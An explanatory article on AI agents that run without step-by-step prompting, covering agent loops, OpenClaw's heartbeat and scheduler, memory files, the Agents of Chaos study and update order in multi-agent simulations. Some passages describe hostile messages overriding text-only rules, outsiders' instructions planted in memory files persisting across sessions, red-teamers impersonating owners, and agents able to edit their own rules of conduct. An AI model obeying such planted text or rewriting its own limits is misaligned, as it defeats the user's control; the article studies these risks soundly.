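# AI agents that run without a human prompting each step

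## From answering a prompt to running in a loop

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to choose an action, carries it out, and gives the result back to the model so that it can choose the next one. A chatbot acts once for each message from a person, while an agent can continue for hundreds of steps without another message, and a timer or another agent can start it again later. Agents of this kind now write software, answer customers and manage people's calendars. Most companies still use them cautiously. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes two main patterns in mid-2026: internal tools whose output an employee or an automatic test can check, and customer-facing agents with a narrow task and strict limits. Consumers run agents with far fewer restrictions, since they don't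 need a risk department's approval.

### The parts of an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text that plausibly follows it. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; a thousand tokens are roughly 750 English words. For each new token, the model computes the probability of every candidate and the software around it picks one. This repeats until the output is complete. The model keeps no record of earlier calls, so anything meant to influence its output must be in the context, which is all the text it reads in that call: instructions, earlier exchanges, files and incoming messages. The context has a maximum length.

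A tool is a function that the model can request by writing its name and a few details in an agreed format, such as "search the web for this phrase" or "open this file". The model only produces text, so the harness, the ordinary software around the model, detects the request, runs the function and adds the result to the context. The harness also assembles the context and determines whether to call the model again. Reid and colleagues use a separate word, "scaffold", for the additional software that provides tools and memory, though many writers use "harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably.

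A step is one pass in which the model reads its context and chooses an action, and the harness carries it out. An agent loop is the program that repeats these steps, and a run is the whole series from start to stop. The agent's environment is everything outside it that it can observe or change, including files, websites, accounts and other agents. Describing a model as "choosing" or "planning" doesn't settle what goes on inside it. Reid and colleagues use "plans" to mean that a system produces output that people would associate with planning if it came from a human.

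### One inbox, sorted twice

Suppose a woman has forty unread emails and uses a chatbot to sort them. She copies the first few into the chat window and asks which need an answer, and the model returns a list. She then archives two newsletters, flags an invoice, and copies in the next batch. She has to copy in each batch herself, so the sorting stops if she leaves her desk.

With an agent, she writes one instruction: sort the unread mail, archive newsletters, label invoices and draft replies without sending them. She connects her mail account and starts the program. The harness builds the first context from her instruction and a description of the available tools. The model outputs a request to list the unread messages. The harness fetches the list, adds it to the context and calls the model again. The model then outputs a request to open the first message, then one to label it as an invoice,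 and so on down the list. An unclear email may lead to a search through last year's mail for the sender's name, which she didn't ask for or foresee. When the model outputs a closing summary with no tool request, the harness ends the run. If she has set a timer, a new run begins at seven the next morning.

The chatbot's cycle fits in one line:

y(t) = M(history, x(t))

Here M is the model, x(t) is the person's message number t, the history is the conversation up to that point, and y(t) is the reply. Nothing further happens until x(t+1) arrives. The agent's cycle takes two lines:

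a(t) = M(c(t))

c(t+1) = U(c(t), a(t), o(t), m(t))

The context at step t is c(t), and a(t) is the action the model chooses from it. The environment's response to that action is o(t), and m(t) is any messages from other agents. U is the harness's rule for building the next context from all of these, often by adding the new text at the end. The human message x(t) no longer appears, since the loop can run without one, but a human message can still arrive as part of the incoming text.

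A step's trigger is whatever causes it to begin. In a chat, the trigger is always the person. In the inbox run, it is nearly always the previous step's tool result. In other set-ups, it may be a timer, an event such as a new file, or a message from another agent. Agents that exchange messages usually act asynchronously, with no shared clock or fixed order of turns.

The software usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same context can lead to different actions. M is therefore not strictly a function, and it would be more exact to write that the harness draws a(t) from a probability distribution π(a | c(t)). The two cycles differ in their software, and the same model can serve in both. Many current chatbots run a short agent loop inside a single reply, searching the web several times before they answer, and then wait for x(t+1).

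The person still shapes what the agent does. She sets the goal, which appears in the first context and has to be carried into later ones, and she grants permissions by connecting some accounts and not others. She, or a company on her behalf, also chooses the model, the harness, the triggers and the bounds, which are limits on steps, time, tokens or money that the harness enforces whatever the model outputs. Permissions can be weaker than they look. The instruction "Send none" is only text in the context, so if the mail tool can send, the drafts stay unsent only if the model complies. A mail connection without the right to send would enforce the restriction in software.

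### From the textbook agent to OpenClaw

Computer scientists described this cycle long before language models could take part in it. In "Intelligent Agents", chapter 2 of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig use the word "agent" for anything we can regard as taking in information about its surroundings with sensors and acting on those surroundings with actuators, the parts that carry out its actions. A software agent receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by writing to a screen or a file or by sending packets. An agent's behaviour is a function from the history of everything it has perceived to its next action. For a language-model agent, the context c(t) takes the place of this history, but it also holds the agent's own past actions, and the harness may have cut parts of it.

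Russell and Norvig's running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If its square is dirty, it cleans; otherwise it moves to the other square. Once both squares are clean, it keeps moving back and forth forever. They write that a better vacuum cleaner would do nothing once it was sure both squares were clean, and would check again from time to time if dirt could come back. Designers of language-model agents also have to decide when an agent should stop and when it should start again.

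The textbook definition of an agent is very broad. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that if any input counts as sensing and any output as acting, every program is an agent. Under their narrower definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts in ways that affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not qualify because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and "then goes into a coma, waiting to be called again".

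A plain chatbot fails the second test, as the payroll program does. Whether it fails the first is arguable, since its replies affect what the person types next. The inbox agent passes both tests within a run, because a newsletter that it archives is missing from the next listing it reads. Franklin and Graesser let goals that somebody else designed into the software count as "its own agenda", and they accept that a thermostat qualifies as an agent. Their definition therefore describes a kind of loop and doesn't imply intelligence. The task doesn't determine whether software is an agent either. They argue that a spell checker that a writer starts by hand is typically just a program, while one that watches the typing and corrects on the fly might well be an agent.

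The language-model version of the cycle took a form that many later systems copied in 2022. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, wrote the context as the full list of observations and actions so far:

c(t) = (o(1), a(1), …, o(t−1), a(t−1), o(t))

In their numbering, observation o(t) comes just before action a(t). They then added a second kind of action, the "thought", which is text that changes nothing in the environment and brings back no observation, but joins the context and so can affect later steps. In their question-answering tests, the model, Google's PaLM-540B, could do three things besides writing thoughts: search Wikipedia for an entry, look up a phrase on the page, or finish with an answer. It received three to six worked examples and, for the main results, no extra training.

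On Fever, which tests whether a model can check claims against Wikipedia, this set-up reached 60.9% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for the same loop without thoughts and 56.3% for reasoning without any lookup. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one article, it scored slightly lower than reasoning alone, at 27.4% compared with 29.4%. Yao and colleagues read a sample of the failures and found a recurring pattern in which the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

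Researchers disagree about how much the thoughts contributed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the method's success in a text game, ALFWorld, mainly to worked examples that closely resembled the test problems, and found that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, affected performance. This is a serious objection to the claim that interleaved thoughts improve planning, but not to the loop as software, which runs the same way whatever explains the model's choices.

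ReAct's question-answering loop ended when the model answered the question it was given. In the spring of 2023, hobbyists began to give such loops open-ended goals. Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT on 30 March, a few weeks after OpenAI's GPT-4 model came out. The user entered a role and an objective with up to five sub-goals, and GPT-4 broke the work into sub-tasks and worked through them using web browsing and file tools. BabyAGI, from the same spring, ran a similar loop over a task list that the model kept extending.

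AutoGPT became the top trending project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, but it worked rather badly. Errors compounded because the program used its own output as feedback, and runs often repeated one sub-task endlessly. Developers blamed a lack of memory, since the model's input no longer included what the agent had already done. These loops also cost money. GPT-4 then cost at least about $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written, so a step that read 4,000 tokens and wrote 500 cost 15 cents, and a hundred such steps cost $15.

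Those failures occurred in the systems of 2023 and are a poor guide to current ones. OpenAI gave developers a standard way to let models request functions, and in late 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting agents to outside tools. AI companies also began to train models to work in a loop. Reid and colleagues emphasize reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a task, an automatic check such as a software test scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. They date the rapid improvement from late 2024 and find it clearest in programming, where such checks are easy to run. They also credit better harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but describe agents that still fabricate answers and lose track of a task over long contexts.

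Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published OpenClaw in November 2025. It had several earlier names, including Clawdbot and Moltbot. People install the agent on their own machines and reach it through chat services they already use, such as WhatsApp and Discord (Binns, 2026). In a January 2026 post on the OpenClaw site, Steinberger wrote that his weekend project had gathered over 100,000 stars on GitHub in two months and drawn two million visitors in a single week.

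OpenClaw differs from AutoGPT mostly in what happens between tasks. AutoGPT started when a user gave it an objective, whereas OpenClaw stays on. *OpenClaw and Ollama in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts OpenClaw with systems that respond only to explicit inputs, because its agents can also start actions based on internal goals or a schedule. One mechanism for this is the heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at fixed intervals, every 30 minutes by default according to *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper examines how users set limits on OpenClaw by writing rules of conduct in a text file, which the harness inserts into the context at every call. As in the "send none" problem, these rules exist only as text, so a hostile message that reaches the context can override them. The paper's review of the source code as of March 2026 found no hard-coded checks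 at the point where the agent invokes a tool.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A person is in the loop at a step if the harness holds the action until she approves it, as when she clicks "send" on each draft the inbox agent writes. She is on the loop if the action goes ahead while she watches and can intervene. For example, she might watch the agent label her mail and stop it when it labels a letter from the bank as a newsletter. She is out of the loop if she does neither while the system runs, for example because she is asleep. Reading the log the next morning may let her repair some of the night's steps, but she was still out of the loop when they ran.

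Approving a step is also a smaller role than prompting one. In a chat, the person decides what comes next, but at an approval checkpoint the agent has already proposed the action and the person mainly allows or refuses it.

These positions apply to single steps, not whole products. A harness can require approval for sending and deleting mail but not for labelling it. The same person is then out of the loop when the agent labels a message at step 14 and in the loop when it tries to send a reply at step 15. Her position can also change without any change to the settings. If she is on the loop and looks away when her phone rings, she is no longer on it. An assurance that a system "keeps a human in the loop" is worth little until somebody specifies which steps it covers.

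An agent set up to run in a loop can also go back to relying on human prompts. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested OpenClaw agents with heartbeats and with cron jobs, which are tasks scheduled for a particular time, such as a briefing at seven every morning. In principle, an agent could write its own to-do list into either mechanism and work through it with nobody present. But the scheduled tasks often failed to start, and a person would notice and restart the job or send the agent a message such as "check email". Even after fixing the set-up, the researchers had not seen an agent organise its own continuing work in this way without explicit instructions from its operators.

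## One step of an unattended agent, from wake-up to wait

A language model doesn't run between calls, so another program has to monitor the time, the mailbox and the chat channels, and call the model when something happens. In OpenClaw this program is the gateway, the part of the harness that runs all day and connects the model to chat services, tools, files and a scheduler. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the scheduler runs in the gateway process, not inside the model. In *Agents of Chaos*, somebody who noticed a stalled job did the gateway's work by hand by typing "check email".

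### Half past ten

Suppose the woman with the forty unread emails has installed OpenClaw and left its heartbeat on. Her checklist has one item, to look for urgent mail, and at 10:30 she is in a meeting.

The gateway's timer runs out, which triggers the step. Before calling the model, the gateway checks several conditions for skipping the heartbeat, such as the agent already being busy. None applies this morning.

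The gateway then assembles the context. It starts with the system prompt, the text that a harness places before everything else, and adds several files from the agent's workspace, a folder of plain text on the machine. By default, it also includes the agent's main conversation so far. The heartbeat prompt comes last. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* specifies that the harness sends this prompt word for word as a user message, so the model receives the timer's text where it would receive a message from her.

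In symbols, the first context of run number k is

c(k, 1) = (S, F(k), H(k), P)

where S is the system prompt, F(k) is the workspace files as they stand when the run begins, H(k) is the conversation history, and P is the heartbeat prompt. S and P hardly change from one heartbeat to the next. Apart from changes elsewhere in the environment, such as an archived newsletter, whatever an earlier run passes on to this one has to go through F(k) or H(k).

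The model reads this context and outputs a request to list the unread mail, which the gateway carries out, completing one step. The returned list triggers a second step, in which the model requests the text of a message from her landlord. In the third step, it requests that a line be added to today's log file saying that the landlord wants an answer by noon. The harness saves the conversation automatically, but a note is normally added to a memory file only if the model requests it with an ordinary tool call.

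In the fourth step, the model outputs a two-line warning and no tool request. The gateway sends the warning to her phone, if she has configured a destination for such messages, and the run ends. The agent then waits until 11:00 with no model running for her. During that time, it consists of a folder of files, a stored conversation and a timer entry. If somebody rewrites the checklist at 10:45, the 11:00 run uses the new version.

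### What can start a step

A human message can always start a step. Six other triggers need no person at that moment:

- A tool result, which starts the next step within a run.
- A heartbeat, which comes round at a fixed interval and prompts a general check.
- A scheduled job, which starts at a set time with a particular task.
- An external event, such as a new email or the end of a long computation.
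- A message from another agent.
- A wake-up that the agent scheduled for itself in an earlier step.

Scheduled jobs in OpenClaw can run once ("in 20 minutes"), at a fixed interval, or by a cron expression, a compact code from Unix systems for recurring times. Cron expressions can cause errors unrelated to AI. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* gives the example of a user who writes "0 9 15 * 1" to run a job at nine in the morning on the 15th, but only if the 15th is a Monday. The scheduler instead runs the job on every 15th and every Monday. That makes five or six runs a month instead of at most one, and each is a full run of the agent.

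OpenClaw's *Automation* lists incoming email and webhooks among the ways external events reach the agent. Webhooks are messages that one web service sends to another when something happens. The scheduler can also start a job when a particular command finishes, or when a long-running program prints a line that matches a pattern. A small script can also check a condition as often as every 30 seconds. The harness calls the model only if the script reports a change, so a script that finds no change can run 2,880 times in a day without a model call. OpenClaw's developers warn that a script that reports nothing when its own check fails "looks healthy while broken".

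A message from another agent often arrives through the same channel as a message from a person. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agents shared Discord servers with their owners and other people, and received both human instructions and each other's messages there.

Self-scheduled wake-ups come closest to the everyday idea of an agent that acts on its own. In OpenClaw, a recurring job can have a minimum and a maximum waiting time. During a run, the model can propose when the next check should take place, and the harness forces the proposal into the permitted range:

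wait = min(max(w, a), b)

Here w is the wait the model proposes, a is the minimum and b is the maximum. With limits of 15 minutes and 4 hours, a proposal of 5 minutes becomes 15 minutes, and one of a day becomes 4 hours. The harness makes this correction silently, and it discards the proposal if the run fails or times out. The wait begins when the run ends.

OpenClaw also has a chat command, /loop, that lets an agent's owner create a repeating task without setting an interval. The model then chooses each wait, from one minute to one hour. If the runs themselves take very little time, the task can run from about 24 to about 1,440 times a day.

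### OpenClaw's heartbeat in detail

OpenClaw's default interval between heartbeats is 30 minutes, or one hour if the user signs in through an Anthropic account. By default, OpenClaw doesn't limit heartbeats to certain hours, so a 30-minute interval produces 48 every 24 hours, including overnight. If the user sets active hours from 09:00 to 22:00, the window includes the starting time but not the closing time, so the same interval produces 26 heartbeats over 13 hours.

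These counts are maxima, because the gateway skips some heartbeats without calling the model. As OpenClaw documented the rules in mid-2026, the outcome depended on the situation when the timer went off:

| Situation | Does the model run? |
|---|---|
| The interval is zero | No, heartbeats are off |
| The time is outside the active hours | No, not until the next tick inside them |
| The active hours start and end at the same time | No, never |
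| The main queue, the conversation or a scheduled job is busy | Not yet; the gateway tries again later |
| A helper agent that this agent started is still working | Yes, unless the user has chosen to wait for it |
| HEARTBEAT.md exists but holds only blank lines, headings or empty items | No |
| HEARTBEAT.md doesn't exist | Yes, without a checklist |
| The checklist has timed tasks and none is due | No |
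| The user has turned off alerts, acknowledgements and status indicators | No |
| The user hasn't chosen a destination for messages | Yes, but the gateway sends nothing to an outside channel |

A user can stop the checks by emptying HEARTBEAT.md, the file that holds the checklist. If the user deletes the file instead, the heartbeat still runs 48 times a day, and the model has to choose what to do without a list. Because of the default destination, a newly installed agent can carry out its checks all day without sending an alert to the user's phone.

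Timed tasks reduce the number of model calls. If the checklist holds only a calendar scan every two hours, the timer still goes off 48 times a day, but the model runs 12 times and the gateway skips the other 36.

The prompt is short. It contains instructions to read HEARTBEAT.md if it exists and follow it strictly, then the line "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", and finally a request to reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. In OpenClaw's example checklist, the agent should scan the inboxes for anything urgent, check in with the user during the day if nothing else is pending, and, when a task is blocked, write down what is missing so that it can ask next time.

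Users can replace the prompt, and small changes in wording may alter how much work an agent takes on. OpenClaw's documentation also explains the looser phrase "Consider outstanding tasks", although the default prompt on the same page doesn't contain it. That phrase encourages the model to pick up an unfinished task that appears only in the conversation, which it should leave alone under the strict wording.

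The gateway looks for HEARTBEAT_OK at the beginning or end of the reply. If the marker is there, the gateway removes it and drops the whole reply if 300 characters or fewer remain. If the model writes, "The landlord wants an answer by noon. HEARTBEAT_OK", the user never receives the message about the landlord, because it has only 37 characters. OpenClaw tells the model to leave the marker out of alerts, but the model may fail to do so. Dropping short replies that contain the marker spares the user dozens of messages a day reporting that nothing happened, but the chat then looks the same whether a check found nothing or never ran.

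Heartbeats also cost money, because each one is a full run. OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat uses about 100,000 tokens with the full conversation history and 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. At 48 heartbeats a day, that is about 4.8 million tokens compared with roughly 100,000 to 240,000. A fresh session is cheaper but leaves H(k) out of the context, so the model has no access to what the user said in the chat that morning unless somebody saved it to a file.

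OpenClaw later merged the heartbeat into its general scheduler. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, setting up an agent now creates an ordinary job named "Proactive check". It normally runs every 30 minutes in the main conversation, waits until the agent is idle, and reports to the owner in a direct message. The marker for a quiet result is now NO_REPLY. The software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md when a job runs. Instead, each job has private notes that the agent can read and change during the run. The default is still up to 48 runs a day. The checklist pitfall also remains, because the job skips a check if its notes are explicitly empty but runs if they are missing.

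### Hermes Agent's heartbeat

In Hermes Agent, a similar program from Nous Research, a user sets a heartbeat for one conversation, with one instruction, such as to check a software deployment every ten minutes and report meaningful changes. The program does not work through a general checklist by default. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* gives a minimum interval of 60 seconds, so a heartbeat could start up to 1,440 runs a day if each finished before the next was due.

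The harness starts a heartbeat only when the conversation is idle and no user message is waiting. It merges missed heartbeats into one run to prevent a burst of identical checks. For example, if the interval is ten minutes and the program is off for five hours, the agent misses 30 heartbeats but runs only once when the program restarts. In a chat service, leaving the conversation clears its heartbeat, and returning later doesn't restore it.

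Hermes also has a marker that suppresses a reply when there is nothing to report. Each heartbeat prompt includes an instruction to answer briefly and stop if nothing meaningful has changed. Nous Research calls this a guard against invented work, and OpenClaw's ban on inferring old tasks has a similar purpose. Both guards are text in the context, whereas the harness enforces the minimum interval in Hermes.

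Hermes has a separate scheduler for standing jobs. Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron* explains that each scheduled job starts in a fresh session with no memory of the user's chat, so the instruction must include everything the agent needs to know. "Do the same as yesterday" would be useless in a scheduled job, though it might work in a heartbeat, where the model can read the conversation.

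### What a step leaves behind

The model keeps no record of earlier calls, so OpenClaw stores an agent's long-term memory in plain text files. The appendix to *Agents of Chaos* describes how these files worked in February 2026. AGENTS.md held the operating instructions, SOUL.md the agent's persona and limits, and USER.md information about the user. The harness inserted these files into the context at every turn, along with the heartbeat checklist and a few others, and by default cut off each file at 20,000 characters. MEMORY.md was for lasting facts, preferences and decisions, and the harness inserted it only in private conversations, not in group chats.

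Running notes went into a daily log with the date as its file name. The researchers concluded that the harness probably didn't load these logs itself, although they couldn't confirm this from the source code. The default operating instructions, kept in a text file, told the model to read today's and yesterday's logs at the start of a session. If the harness didn't load the logs, an agent's knowledge of the previous day depended on whether the model followed this instruction. The model could also search older notes by keyword or by similarity of meaning, but these searches weren't automatic.

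When a conversation nears the maximum context length, the harness compresses it. OpenClaw first ran an extra step that prompted the model to write anything important to the memory files. The user saw no message from this step. Details that the model didn't save and the compressed version left out were missing from the context in later steps. The researchers found memory between sessions fairly unreliable, though they expected it to improve quickly.

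The agent could edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions, so it could change the rules of conduct that users write to limit it. It could also edit the heartbeat checklist. OpenClaw suggests asking the agent in the chat to add a daily calendar check, and offers users a line for the heartbeat prompt that lets the agent replace a stale checklist with a better one. With that line, the model can change its instructions for later heartbeats without a person's approval.

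A small mistake in such a file can last a long time. Suppose the woman writes in the chat, "Don't bother me about the landlord this week." The model saves a note that she doesn't want messages about the landlord, but leaves out "this week". Three weeks later, a final demand arrives. At the next heartbeat, the model follows the note in its context and replies HEARTBEAT_OK. In the notation above, a line that run k adds to an automatically loaded file is part of F(k+1), and it stays in the first context of every later run until somebody removes it or the harness cuts it off.

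Text from outside can become a rule in the same way. If the model copies a sentence into a memory file from an email it is sorting, later runs read that sentence alongside the user's own wishes, usually with no sign of where it came from. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, found that instructions outsiders had planted in an agent's saved files kept taking effect in later sessions, with little sign of fading.

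OpenClaw's users can deliberately give an agent persistent instructions by writing standing orders, which grant it lasting authority over a defined area of work. OpenClaw places these in the same kind of workspace file, usually AGENTS.md, so one file can contain both the user's standing orders and lines the agent added. The private notes of the newer scheduled jobs are narrower in scope, since an agent can update the notes of the job it is running without gaining access to those of other jobs.

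### How often agents start work unasked

*Agents of Chaos* provides the most direct evidence on whether agents use timers and editable checklists to keep themselves working. In February 2026, the researchers ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock, each on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps an agent away from its owner's files. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had Discord, email accounts and unrestricted use of the command line, and they could change any file in their workspace.

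Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers gave the agents tasks and tried to make them fail, for example by impersonating their owners or trying to draw them into endless loops. The study collects cases and doesn't estimate how often each failure occurs. A single case can show that a system is vulnerable, but it is weak evidence about what agents usually do. The observations about self-started work have the same limit, because the researchers report a general pattern without counts.

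People started most of the agents' actions and provided most of the high-level direction. The agents very rarely used heartbeats or scheduled jobs to pursue a goal over time. Instead, they tended to ask for detailed instructions, and one of them, Ash, did so even after it was told to act autonomously. The researchers write that getting these agents to act autonomously was more like traditional programming than one might expect, with natural language in place of code.

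The unreliable scheduler may explain part of this. Some agents had no working scheduled jobs for the first few days. But the pattern continued after an upgrade on 10 February fixed some of the faults. This suggests that the bugs are not the whole explanation, although the study lasted only two weeks and the upgrade came partway through.

The design of the heartbeat is another possible cause. Its prompt directs the model to a checklist, so an agent whose checklist contains no long-term goal has little reason to pursue one at a heartbeat. Developers may also have trained the models to ask before they start something nobody requested. The study can't separate these explanations, because the researchers didn't compare different prompts, or a working scheduler with a faulty one, while keeping other conditions the same.

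Agents that were reluctant to start work sometimes kept going once they had begun. The researchers describe one that spent several hours setting up an email service, which involved researching providers, identifying suitable command-line tools and working through a series of fixes. But setting up the agents' email generally took a lot of human help, and people had to complete Ash's registration. The researchers place the agents at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, meaning they can carry out well-defined sub-tasks alone but can't reliably tell when a situation is beyond their competence and hand it over to a person. Their requests for instructions therefore weren't a sign that they recognised their own limits.

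There seems to be no newer measurement of how often agents start work unasked, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for later models. Ferreira (2026) writes in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that something outside the agent, typically a request, event, command, schedule or tool result, still activates most current systems. The paper is theoretical and has no empirical results, so its description of current systems is an informed judgement.

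Ferreira's paper is mainly about what it calls the activation problem, which is whether an agent should act, and if so when and in what form. In one example, a personal agent receives three updates in quick succession: a serious alarm from a computer system at its user's job, messages from relatives about a school event, and a sign that the user has been sitting still for hours. The agent has to determine which of these to raise now and which can wait. If the relatives' messages were about a child on the way to hospital, the order would change. A heartbeat handles only part of this problem, because it sets when the model checks for updates but leaves the model to determine whether any of them deserves an interruption.

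Whether a heartbeat run counts as self-started depends partly on the definition. The schedule activates it from outside, even if the model then picks a task that nobody mentioned. Anyone counting self-started work would have to record both what woke the agent and where the task came from. In the 10:30 inbox check, a timer woke the agent and the task came from the user. If the agent had instead followed a goal it had added to its own checklist, the timer would still have woken it, but the task would have come from the agent.

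OpenClaw's developers later moved in two directions, though their changes don't settle how agents behave. They gave the model more control over timing, with proposed wake-ups and self-paced loops. As of version 2026.8.1, they also removed an experiment called inferred commitments, in which the software extracted possible follow-ups from conversations and delivered them through the heartbeat. A user who wants a reminder now has to create an explicit job with its own schedule and instructions.

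## How the steps of several agents are ordered in time

The order of events in the 10:30 inbox check was simple because there was only one agent, and each tool result triggered its next step. If the landlord also has an agent, and the two agents exchange proposals for a repair visit, someone has to decide which agent acts first, whether either waits for the other, and how much each can see of what the other has just done. Usually the programmer who writes the harness or the simulation decides, sometimes without noticing. These choices can change the result even if the agents stay the same.

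### Turns, ticks and triggers

Agents that take turns act one at a time, as in chess, and each sees the result of the previous move before it chooses its own. Agents on a shared tick all choose their actions based on the same state of the environment, and those actions take effect together at the next tick of a common clock, as in rock-paper-scissors. Agents that run on triggers act asynchronously, so one agent may finish five steps while another is still on its first. OpenClaw agents that share a Discord server work this way.

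The standard model of a shared tick is the stochastic game. It has n agents and a state s, which describes the whole environment at one moment. At each tick, every agent i chooses an action ai, and the next state is s' with probability

P(s' | s, a1, ..., an)

The bar in the formula means "given". All n actions appear together after it, so the formula doesn't represent the order in which the agents acted. In a common extension, each agent receives only its own partial observation of the state s. This extension fits language-model agents better because their context never contains the whole environment.

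Chess fits this model poorly, because the player who is waiting would have to submit a dummy move at every tick. Terry, Black and colleagues (2020), in *PettingZoo*, which introduced a software library for training several agents together, modelled turns directly. In their agent-environment cycle, only one agent acts at a time. If agent i takes action a in state s, the new state is

s' = Ti(s, a)

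with no chance involved, and ν(s, i, a, j) is the probability that agent j acts next. Random events come from an extra player, the environment, which takes turns like the others. Since ν depends on the state and the last action, the model can also handle a game like Uno, where one card skips a player and another reverses the order.

Terry and colleagues prove that a model in which agents take turns and a model in which they all act on the same tick can each reproduce the other. To reproduce a tick with turns, each of the n agents chooses in turn without seeing the others' choices, and then the environment applies all the choices at once, so one tick becomes n + 1 turns. Similarly, card players who each lay a card face down and then turn them over together are playing the same game as if they had shown their cards simultaneously. Choosing in sequence therefore matters only when an agent can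 see an earlier agent's move, or when that move has already changed the environment.

The practical objection to ticks is that ordinary code processes agents one after another, even when the programmer thinks of them as acting simultaneously. In *Cleanup*, a research game, agents clean a polluted river with beams that stop at the first dirty tile they hit. If one agent's beam clears the near tile first, the other's can pass over it and clean the far tile. Swapping the agents' numbers left the far tile dirty even though their positions and actions were the same, a bug that went unnoticed for years.

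In another game, *Pursuit*, the fleeing players moved at random after the pursuers had moved but before the program checked for captures, so the pursuers' rewards depended partly on luck. When Terry and colleagues removed this randomness, agents trained with one learning method earned 22% more reward on average, and those trained with another earned 16% more.

### Two agents that copy each other

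Suppose two agents always copy each other's last choice. Agent 1 starts with A and agent 2 with B.

| | Both act at once | Agent 1 acts first, then they alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B | A, B |
| After one step | B, A | B, B |
| After two steps | A, B | B, B |
| After three steps | B, A | B, B |

The order in which agents act can determine whether they agree and what they agree on. Suppose agent 1 starts with choice A, agent 2 starts with choice B, and each agent copies the other's current choice whenever it acts. If they act at the same time, they swap choices at every step and never agree. If they take turns, they agree after one step and don't change again. They settle on B if agent 1 goes first and on A if agent 2 does.

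With triggers, the result depends on whether the steps overlap. The agents agree if one finishes before the other reads, but if both read before either acts, they swap and still disagree. If the steps overlap in each round with probability q, independently of earlier rounds, the chance that the agents still disagree after n rounds is qⁿ. When q is one half, that is about one in a thousand after ten rounds.

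Researchers who simulate large groups use this effect deliberately. *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games* updates one randomly selected player at a time to keep the group from getting trapped in oscillation. But agents that run on triggers don't always get this benefit. If two agents have 30-minute heartbeats that both go off on the half hour, they read at almost the same moment every time, so they behave much as if they shared a tick.

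### The dispute over cooperation on a grid

A larger version of this problem divided biologists and physicists in the 1990s. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. They do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator does best. If they play only once, a self-interested player has no reason to cooperate.

Martin Nowak and Robert May (1992), in *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos*, placed such players on a grid. Each cell either cooperated or defected with all its neighbours and had no memory of earlier rounds. After each round, all cells updated at once, each adopting the strategy that had scored highest among itself and its neighbours. For some payoffs, cooperators survived indefinitely in shifting clusters, which suggested that playing only against neighbours could be enough to sustain cooperation.

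Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary games and computer simulations*, repeated the calculation with cells that updated asynchronously. Cooperation collapsed, and defectors took over the grid. They were concerned more broadly that a computer simulation of many interacting parts may behave differently from the real system. Animals and people don't all revise their behaviour at the same time, so the lasting cooperation could have resulted from updating every cell at once.

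Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May (1994) replied in *Spatial Games and the Maintenance of Cooperation* that, with other payoffs, cooperators and defectors could also coexist under asynchronous updates. The two results are compatible, because a single collapse shows that the update schedule can decide the outcome but doesn't show that cooperation always needs synchronous updates.

A small example shows how the schedule has this effect. The players stand in a long line, so each has two neighbours. For each cooperating neighbour, a cooperator earns 1 and a defector earns 1.5. Nobody earns anything from a defecting neighbour. At the start, there is one defector among cooperators. It scores 3, its two neighbours score 1 each, and the cooperators further away score 2 each.

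If all cells update at once, both neighbours of the defector copy it, which makes three defectors in a row. The two outer defectors now score only 1.5 each. The cooperators beside them each have a cooperating neighbour that scores 2, so they keep cooperating and the line stops changing. If cells update one at a time, the first neighbour to update copies the defector, which leaves two defectors scoring 1.5 each. When the original defector's other neighbour updates, it has a defector scoring 1.5 on one side and a cooperator scoring 2 on the other, so it keeps cooperating. The line ends with two defectors instead of three. In this case, updating one at a time slightly helps cooperation, whereas in Huberman and Glance's work it destroyed cooperation.

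In other games, the schedule hardly matters. *Evolution of Cooperation in Spatial Traveler's Dilemma Game* found very similar results with synchronous and asynchronous updates in a game where two players each claim a sum of money and the one who claims less earns a bonus. The right schedule also depends on what the simulation represents. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* uses synchronous updates for populations whose generations don't overlap and asynchronous updates for those whose generations do.

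The players in these studies follow fixed rules and are not language models, but the same caution applies to simulations of language-model agents. If agents cooperate when they act on a shared tick, researchers should repeat the test with irregular timing before expecting agents that run on triggers to cooperate too.

### A simulated town with a shared clock

*Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) describes the best-known early society of language-model agents, a small simulated town where time advanced in ticks shared by all residents. A language model chose what each resident did. At every tick, a server moved the residents, updated objects such as a stove, and sent each resident a description of the people and objects within its visual range.

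The harness stored these observations as dated sentences in a list called the memory stream. The full list was too long for the context, so the harness gave each memory a score and selected the highest:

score = recency + importance + relevance

A memory's recency score fell as time passed since the harness last retrieved it. The model rated each memory's importance, giving a break-up a higher rating than breakfast. Relevance measured how close the memory was in meaning to the current situation. The model also occasionally wrote general conclusions from recent memories, such as that a resident was devoted to his research, and the harness added them to the list of memories.

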